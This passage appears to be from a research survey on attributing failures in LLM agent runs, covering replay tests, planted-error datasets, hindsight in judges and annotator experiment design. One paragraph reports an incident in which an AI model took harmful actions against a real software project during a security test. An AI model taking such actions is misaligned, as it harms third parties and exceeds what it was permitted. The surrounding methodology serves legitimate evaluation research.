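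The test also cannot show whether the agent should have known better, so a label can pass even when hindsight has placed it on a blameless step. The test is much better at exposing labels on symptoms, such as step 14.

### Re-running real failures

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. They collected 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and asked 13 language models to name one step in each run and supply a replacement action. A program restored the environment and checked that every earlier tool result matched the original run exactly. The original agent then continued five times with the replacement and five times with its own action.

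The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, although the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. Five of the 62 runs never succeeded, whichever model corrected them. Corrections at the step that most other models had chosen worked better than corrections elsewhere (48.1 points against 30.5). Agreement among models therefore helped identify steps where a correction would work, but many corrections at less popular steps also worked.

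In one 44-step run, the only fault in the final result was a missing or incomplete email to the customer. Nine models rewrote the email at step 43. With their rewrites, the agent succeeded four or five times out of five, compared with once when it sent its original email. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none without the lookup. Both steps seem to pass this check, though the difference at step 34 could be due to luck.

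Another model also chose step 34 but had the agent look up a different order, and only one continuation succeeded. The result always depends on both the step and the particular correction, so a poor correction can make a good label fail the test. A correction can even make the outcome worse, as when one model changed the amount of a refund at step 42 and all five continuations failed, whereas three of five had succeeded with the original amount.

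The success rate without a correction varies widely between collections, which is why it matters to compare corrected runs with uncorrected ones. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. They cite a rate of 6.9% for unguided re-runs in SymFail, another team's collection.

In *MASIF* (2026), researchers restored runs by teams of agents at a step annotated as an "implicit failure" and continued each run with either the original step or a correction by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of seven configurations, the correction rescued substantially more failed runs than repeating the original step did. In one set of mathematics runs, however, repeating the original step rescued 42.1% of the failures, and the correction brought no clear extra benefit. Without that comparison, the rescues in the corrected runs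 would have looked like evidence that the labels were right.

Correcting one step often isn't enough to rescue a failed run. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model diagnose 298 failed coding runs and repair the step it judged responsible. This rescued 50.3% of them, and allowing up to five edits raised the figure to 67.1%. A repair counted only if the run succeeded twice. This partly guards against luck, but a run with an even chance of success would still pass twice a quarter of the time. When one repair failed, the model may have chosen the wrong step or repaired the right one badly.

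### Few tests of human labels

Canale and Soulis tested diagnoses by language models, as did Wang and colleagues, but there is much less evidence about labels by people. Wang and colleagues compared their model's answers with human labels on 208 failed coding runs from the collection described in *CodeTracer*. The annotators had traced each failure back from the failing test, one link at a time, and could enter the environment where the agent had worked. In 22.6% of the runs, the model's first choice was a step that people had marked, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. Wang and colleagues did not re-run the human-marked steps, so the low agreement does not show whether the model or the annotators were right.

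Most papers on agent failures have this gap. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 of them. One coder found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* replays runs to the identified step and changes that step's input, but observes only three more steps. That can show whether the agent changes course, but often not whether it would have completed the task. It therefore remains largely unknown how often correcting a human-marked step would make the run succeed.

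Replay has already revealed a problem with labels that follow a fixed rule. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied customer-service runs from the τ-bench benchmark in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They looked for the earliest database change after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 of 596 failed runs. In the other failed runs the goal was still reachable, so by convention the label went on the point where the agent gave up.

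As a result, always naming the last step matched 67% to 96% of the labels in the sets where most failures were of this kind. On the failures that replay could confirm, the same rule did little better than chance. The other 530 runs may still have contained decisive errors. Naagarajan and Streif tested whether failure had become inevitable, and an agent that gave up might have succeeded if someone had corrected an earlier misunderstanding.

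### Judges that know the ending

Canale and Soulis also used re-runs to compare judges that had seen a run's ending with judges that had not. Four models read the 62 failing runs step by step, mixed with 25 successful ones, and could replace one action in each run. Three models' corrections worked about as well as those they had proposed after reading the complete run. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did worse without the ending, raising the success rate by 30.6 points instead of 45.2.

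In 40% of the runs, GPT-6.1 Sol intervened earlier than the step it named after reading the whole run. Hindsight bias should have the opposite effect, because knowing the ending would pull the choice towards earlier steps. But the two tasks differed. A model watching a live run could intervene only once, just before an irreversible action, and most of GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions made the agent look something up. Doing that early may have been sensible for a model that did not know what would go wrong.

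### Replaying a whole scenario

Investigators can also use a replay to test a suspected cause other than a step. During a security test in July 2026, an AI model took harmful actions against a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute later replayed the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). In one version, it told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. If the model had acted harmfully only because it thought nobody real was involved, this should have made the attacks less frequent, but it did not. An explanation that seems plausible from the transcript can fail when an investigator changes the supposed cause.

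### Narrowing the search with a successful run

Testing every step of a long run takes many reruns, so in *HPFA* Zhu and colleagues try repairs only where a failed run departs from a successful one. To get a failed and a successful run, they run the same agent on a task up to eight times. If several pairs are possible, they choose the one whose runs are closest in length.

After five rounds of searching, this method had found a step whose repair made the run succeed for 64.6% of the failed runs on a set of math problems, and for 53.4% and 23.0% on two sets of coding problems. AgenTracer, an earlier method that trains a model to find the decisive error, reached 27.3%, 11.5% and 5.0% on the same three sets.

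Zhu and colleagues accept a step as soon as one repaired run succeeds, so some of these steps may have passed by luck. The risk is greater than usual because they drop every task that the agent never solves, leaving only tasks where it sometimes succeeds without help. If a useless repair is followed by success 15% of the time, trying one at each of five irrelevant steps would produce at least one success 56% of the time (1 − 0.85⁵). Repeating the successful repair and comparing it with the original step would identify most of the steps that passed by luck.

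*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, FAMAS, which looks for differences between repeated executions of a task. This can produce a useful list of possible causes, but a step may be more common in failed runs without causing the failures. For example, an agent may search the web more often when a task is hard.

### Repairs that nobody carries out

*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of repairs without re-running the agent. A language model turns the transcript into a graph whose arrows show how an error may have spread from one step to another, then proposes up to four repairs. For each combination of repairs, a program deletes the affected steps from the graph and calculates how far this cuts the paths leading to the failure. Half of the repair score comes from that calculation, and most of the rest comes from the model's own estimate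 of whether the repair would be sufficient.

Jiang and colleagues call these "static" interventions. They leave out the agent's response to the correction. A real agent might ignore the correction or make a new mistake two steps later. It might also have recovered without the correction. The graph can also be wrong, and deleting steps from it will not reveal an arrow that the model left out.

In the assembled-team runs of Who&When, the method's choice matched the human-labelled step 44.4% of the time. This measures agreement with the labels, so it cannot be used to check them. Static interventions are still useful for finding steps that may be at fault because they take few resources, especially for systems such as the telecommunications networks that Jiang and colleagues also studied, where repeating an agent's actions could be risky.

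### Planting a known error

A researcher who plants an error knows where it is without asking an annotator. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, has 12,326 labels of this kind. It replays a recorded run up to a chosen step, adds an instruction that makes the agent go wrong there, and lets the agent continue. AgenTracer's training data also includes planted errors, along with labels from re-runs. But AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, which Who&When Pro argues may also change the steps before the planted error.

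A planted error doesn't always make the run fail. Wang and colleagues planted 3,868 errors in 297 successful coding runs, after checking that the unaltered runs still succeeded when replayed. Only 35.7% of the errors led to failure. Duplicating a retry loop caused failure 99.2% of the time, while cutting off part of the agent's context caused it only 0.4% of the time. Anyone collecting these cases therefore has to run each altered version to the end and keep only the ones that fail.

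The type of error planted also affects how skilled a reader appears. On 1,354 runs with a planted error, the model used by Wang and colleagues named the exact step 36.9% of the time. It found corrupted tool arguments 95.6% of the time but deleted edits only 4.4% of the time. The second figure is misleading because a deleted edit leaves no step to mark, and the model's answer was within one step of the gap 87.8% of the time. Anyone who plants omissions should decide beforehand which neighbouring step counts as correct.

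### Are planted errors too easy to find?

Planting an error can leave traces that reveal its location. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based program that judged each step without seeing the others. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found the planted error from the agent's written reasoning in 100% and 95.2% of the runs. In the first system, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so a reader could find nearly every error by looking for the last step with any reasoning.

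Models trained on these labels learned the shortcut. They found the planted step at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps. The accuracy of models without that training fell by at most nine points.

AFTraj, another collection, contains both kinds of error. The word-based program found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did no better on planted errors, finding 48.1% of them and 54.5% of the natural ones. The comparison is imperfect because all the coding failures were planted, while most failures in tool-using tasks were natural. In the tool-using tasks alone, the program's advantage on planted errors was 12.5 percentage points, down from 45.7 overall, and could be due to chance.

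Deng and colleagues' best result was 80.3% on a sample from Who&When Pro, which has planted errors, and 52.7% on Who&When. The older methods they tested also did much better on the planted errors. But the runs in the two collections differ in many ways, and any mistakes in Who&When's human labels would also lower the scores there.

None of these comparisons tested human readers, who may miss the cues that a word-based program uses or notice different ones. Collectors can reduce the risk by planting mistakes that agents often make on their own, such as acting on an unchecked assumption. They can also show a few people individual steps, without the rest of the run, and ask them to pick out the planted one. If that proves easy, success on these runs is weak evidence that an annotator can trace a natural failure. Adding a smaller set of natural failures, each with a step that has passed the re-run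 test, would also help.

### Cost, irreversible actions and corrections that help too much

Testing every step of a 145-step transcript, with 20 continuations in each of two conditions, would take 5,800 continuations. It is more practical to test only the steps that annotators have marked, along with any earlier step that someone seriously suspects. Canale and Soulis used small models as agents to keep the cost down, but the results may not apply to a stronger agent, which could recover from mistakes that make a weaker one fail.

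Researchers cannot restore some runs, for example when the agent has emailed a real customer or the company hosting the model has replaced that model. A simulated copy of the environment avoids some of these problems, but it has to reproduce whatever made the original agent fail.

Sometimes the agent does not carry out the correction. *DoVer* (2025) tests suspected causes by editing the messages of the agent that directs the others, and uses a language model to judge whether the intervention took effect. If the other agents ignored the edited instruction, another failure is no evidence against the label. Editing messages also cannot repair a failure that came from a missing tool.

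The opposite problem is a correction that gives the agent the answer. In the sales example, a researcher could correct step 14 by typing the right sales figure into the report. Nearly every continuation would then succeed, even though the file name at step 14 had nothing to do with the failure. A fair correction changes only the decision under test and adds no information the agent could not have had at that point. Canale and Soulis therefore allowed only a single replacement action and removed free-text explanations from it, so that the judge could not pass the agent a plan.

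A researcher can also insert the same hint at an unrelated step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a method, REFLECT, that includes these wrong-step controls. If the agent succeeds just as often with the hint at the unrelated step as at the marked one, the information in the hint probably caused the success, and the marked step may not have mattered.

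## Measuring whether annotators blame too late or too early

A researcher can measure whether annotators tend to blame too early or too late by using runs where the decisive error is well established. Such runs come from re-run tests and planted errors, and annotators can help produce them. For *TrajAudit*, Wang and colleagues had annotators write a corrected version of the step they had labelled, without looking at the reference solution, and then resumed the agent from the corrected step.

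### Three figures to report

A few extreme labels can distort the average signed displacement (label step minus reference step). For example, one label that is 120 steps late outweighs a hundred that are one step early. A researcher should therefore also report the share of labels that are late, which counts each late label once, however late it is. Neither figure shows what attracted the annotators, so the researcher also needs the share of labels that fall exactly on the first visible sign.

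Someone has to identify the first visible sign of the error in each run before anyone looks at the labels. Otherwise, they may be tempted to conclude that the wrong step that annotators chose most often was the most visible one.

The label and the reference step also have to follow the same definition. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses 88 runs from Who&When to compare the human-labelled decisive step with the "origin", the earliest step where the run went off course in a way that led to the failure. An origin before the decisive step is consistent with both definitions, so the paper treats only a later origin as a real disagreement.

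### Random labels can look late

Suppose an annotator picks a step at random from a 27-step run whose reference step is step 7. These are the median length of a failed run and the median position of the decisive error in the collection by Zhao and colleagues. The random picks average step 14, so the labels are seven steps late on average, and 74% of them are late. This happens even though the annotator has no preference for late steps, because 20 steps come after step 7 and only six come before it.

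For a run of n steps with its reference at step r, random labelling gives:

*average displacement = (n + 1) / 2 − r*

*share of late labels = (n − r) / n*

Random labels can also look early. In *LongRCA Bench*, they would be about 72 steps late on average in the software-repair runs, but about 17 steps early in the travel-planning runs, where the reference step tends to come in the second half. A researcher comparing these averages could conclude that people reason differently about code and travel, even if the labels were random.

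Annotators who are unsure probably don't choose evenly among all the steps, so the random baseline may be too low. Rules that always name the same step sometimes match a surprising number of labels. Xu and Gao found that always naming the fourth turn was right for 25.8% of the failures in AFTraj's test set. Naagarajan and Streif ran a published method on the assembled-team runs of Who&When, and it matched 15.1% of the labels, slightly fewer than always naming the first step (15.9%). They recommend comparing every judge with the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. It would be worth comparing human annotators with these rules too.

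### How many labels the error message attracts

Now suppose that 100 annotators label the 27-step run, and that an error message first appears at step 16. Forty mark step 7 and 25 mark step 16. The other 35 labels are spread over the remaining 25 steps, an average of 1.4 per step. If stray labels are equally common at every step, about 1.4 of the labels on each of steps 7 and 16 are stray too.

| Position | Labels | Expected strays | Excess |
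|---|---|---|---|
| Step 7, the reference step | 40 | 1.4 | 38.6 |
| Step 16, the first visible sign | 25 | 1.4 | 23.6 |
| The other 25 steps | 35 | 35 | 0 |

The error message therefore received about 24 more labels than chance would give. The other two figures would not show this. If the strays are evenly spread, the average displacement is +4.8 steps and 52% of the labels are late, both lower than random labelling would give. A researcher who looked only at those two figures might decide that these annotators had no problem with late labels, although a quarter of the annotators marked the error message.

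The estimate of 24 is fairly rough. Even if the annotators worked independently, the 95% interval for the share of labels on step 16 is about 18% to 34%. Stray labels may also cluster late in a run, where more things look wrong. One way to check for this is to use the neighbouring steps as the baseline. If steps 14, 15, 17 and 18 have four labels each, the excess at step 16 falls to 21.

With many runs, the researcher can also record how far through its run each label falls, move the labels to the same relative positions in other runs, and count how many land on an error message. This shows how often annotators would label an error message just because they tend to choose steps at a certain point in a run, such as about two-thirds of the way through.

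Runs with no visible sign, or where the decisive error is itself the first visible sign, are no use for this comparison. The most informative comparison is between runs like the git run and runs where an error message comes before the decisive error, such as the one with the missing sudo program. If annotators favour the message in both kinds of run, they are drawn to the message rather than to the end of the transcript.

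### How people search for errors in agents' work

Several recent user studies show that people easily overlook errors that produce no message. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defective code still passed the visible checks, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

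Participants easily noticed the defects that made the checks fail. This result exaggerates the effect of an error message, because a comment beside the failed checks told participants what was wrong. The participants also didn't know from the start that there was something to find, as annotators of failed runs do.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. It could not find the youth price in six attempts, so it made an estimate, and only three of the participants noticed. Some participants examined the record only if the final answer looked wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means that they start their search from a symptom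 of the error.

In the second study, participants used one of three kinds of summary to decide whether a finished answer was correct. They rejected 39% of the wrong answers when the summary was a flowchart of the agent's actions and 65% when it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the formats may not explain the whole gap. But people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had seemed reasonable. An annotator who judges the git run by whether its process seems reasonable would see an agent look for a repository, create a branch and build the pages in a sensible order.

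Better displays can make people more confident without making them much more accurate. In the third study, an interface that linked requirements and assumptions to the record raised accuracy only from 73% to 77%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among people who accepted a wrong answer, average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Anyone who collects confidence ratings from annotators should therefore check the ratings against runs with known answers before relying on them.

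In *AgentStepper*, the closest of these studies to debugging, Hutter and Pradel (2026) gave 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates records of failed coding agents. Each participant had 12 minutes to find a bug in the program that ran the agent. Participants found the bug in 2 of 12 attempts with raw logs, and in 6 of 10 with a debugger that summarised each event and displayed the code changes.

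One of the bugs resembled the silent move in the git run. A tool reported success, but the agent's change had never reached the code. Readers could see in the debugger that the files had not changed, while the log showed only the success message. If a label collector displays the current folder and the changed files beside each step, annotators may find more silent errors and place fewer labels on the eventual error message.

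None of these results measures how many steps too early or too late people place an error, because the participants were judging answers, fixing code or describing bugs. Researchers could measure this by also asking participants which step went wrong. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), for example, six people summarised the errors they found in two failed runs, and asking them for step numbers would have been a small addition.

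### An experiment with four groups

To test whether knowing the outcome changes which step annotators blame, a researcher can randomly assign them to four groups. Two groups are told whether each run succeeded, and two are not. In each pair, one group gets the whole transcript at once and the other sees one step at a time. All four groups label the same failed runs, whose decisive errors are known, mixed with successful runs so that annotators who aren't told the outcome can't assume a run failed.

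All annotators must answer the same question after reading the whole run. "Where did the agent fail?" would reveal the outcome, so the researcher might ask which step did most to put the task at risk. The groups that see one step at a time also record any suspicions as they go, and cannot change those records later.

The transcript itself may reveal the outcome, so the researcher should ask the uninformed groups at the end whether they think the run succeeded. If nearly all of them guess correctly, the experiment has not really tested the effect of knowing the outcome.

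The main comparison is between annotators who knew the outcome and those who did not. If those who knew it place more labels before the reference step, this supports the worry about hindsight. If they place more labels on the reference step, knowing the outcome helped them. The researcher can also check whether knowing the outcome affects annotators less when they read one step at a time. This is plausible because they can't skip to the end and then search backwards for a step to blame.

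### The same opening with two endings

A second experiment isolates outcome bias by pairing the same opening steps with two different endings. The researcher restores the agent's state just after a chosen step and runs it repeatedly from there until at least one run succeeds and one fails. The chosen step has to stay unchanged, unlike in the repairs that Zhu and colleagues try.

Suppose the git run has two continuations. In one, the agent prints the name of its folder at step 10, notices the mistake and finishes the site correctly. In the other, it carries on until the error at step 23. Each annotator reads one version and rates step 2 from 0 (careless) to 10 (sound), given what the agent knew at the time. The agent did the same thing with the same information in both versions, so the average ratings should be about equal. If they are 6 after the success and 3 after the failure, the ending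 has changed how people judge the step.

Both endings in this example show that the move at step 2 had failed. If only one did, its readers would have a factual reason to rate the step differently. The researcher should also look for pairs of similar length, since a long, messy failure could bore or irritate readers and so affect their ratings.

A third group can rate the step after reading only the opening. Comparing its ratings with those of the other two groups shows whether failure lowers people's opinion of the step, success raises it, or both.

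The researcher can use the same runs to separate outcome bias from hindsight bias. Suppose the researcher continues the agent 20 times from step 2 and it fails 12 times. Annotators can estimate the chance of failure from that point, and the researcher can compare their estimates with the observed rate of 60%. If annotators who saw the failure say 85%, they are exaggerating how foreseeable it was. If they say 60% but still rate the step lower than annotators who saw the success, they show outcome bias without hindsight bias.

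A lower rating does not necessarily change a label. If knowing that the agent failed lowers every step's rating by two points, the lowest-rated step remains the same. Labels are more likely to change if that knowledge mainly lowers the ratings of odd but harmless steps. Annotators should therefore rate several steps from the shared opening, including one that is clearly sound.

### Telling the explanations apart

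Annotators may misplace a label because they know the outcome, but a conspicuous error message, tiredness or an unclear definition could also be responsible. The researcher can vary each of these while keeping the transcripts the same.

| Explanation | What to vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the outcome | Whether annotators know the result | Labels move when they know it, and ratings of a shared step depend on the ending |
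| A conspicuous error message | How prominently the message appears | A plainer message attracts fewer labels, even when the outcome is hidden |
| Fatigue | The order of transcripts in a session | The same transcript gets worse labels when it comes later |
| An unclear definition | A one-line instruction or a full definition with examples | The full definition moves labels to the reference step, though annotators list the same contributing steps |

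The simplest way to vary the error message is to show the same text in red to some annotators and in ordinary type to others. Moving the message is a stronger test but can make the run unrealistic. Xu and Gao ran a similar test on models by extending the agent's written reasoning past the planted error. Of 536 correct answers from three models without special training, only one moved to the new end of the reasoning. The specially trained models seldom moved their answers there either, even when they became inaccurate, so a researcher should count the labels that move away from the reference step as well as those that move with the message.

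Fatigue is harder to recognise because the direction of the error it causes depends on where annotators start reading. A tired annotator who starts at the top may settle for an odd early step, while one who works backwards may stop at the error message. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes an earlier study in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details. But in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They saw their first-round results before starting the second, so feedback and practice may have outweighed any tiredness.

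There is better evidence that definitions matter, at least for models. Naagarajan and Streif asked a model to find the decisive step in two sets of their airline customer-service runs, where most labels, by convention, marked the point where the agent gave up. The model matched 41% of the labels in one set and 5% in the other. After the researchers explained the convention, it matched 85% and 31%. Much of the model's apparent tendency to blame early steps came from not having been told the convention.

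The evidence on human annotators is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues briefed the annotators of *CUADebug* on the difference between a final symptom and the earliest causal mistake, and those annotators agreed on the exact step in 85.8% of cases before any discussion. Because they did all of the labelling after the briefing, this figure does not show how much the briefing helped.

### How many labels the experiment needs

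Suppose the researcher expects 40% of labels to be late in one condition and 25% in the other. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent labels per condition is

*n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²*

where p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.325. This gives about 152 labels per condition.

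However, labels on the same transcript are not independent, because some transcripts mislead nearly everyone. If each transcript gets m labels with a correlation of ρ between them, and appears in only one condition, the researcher has to multiply the required number of labels by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five labels per transcript and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so each condition needs about 334 labels on 67 transcripts.

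The four-group experiment needs about 668 labels in total, because the two informed groups together form one side of the main comparison. *LongRCA Bench* reports 30 to 40 minutes per label, so the labeling would take roughly 330 to 450 hours, and reading one step at a time would probably add to that.

Giving every group the same transcripts, with different annotators, reduces the number of labels needed because each transcript's difficulty then affects both sides of the comparison equally. The requirement falls to about 106 labels per side (152 × 0.7) if knowing the outcome has the same effect in every run. The effect probably varies, so a small pilot should come first to measure by how much. The researcher also has to account for annotators who label several runs and tend to blame too late in all of them.

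These numbers are enough to test whether knowing the outcome affects the labels, but not whether reading one step at a time reduces that effect. Detecting a difference of 15 percentage points between the effect with step-by-step reading and the effect without it would take about four times as many labels.
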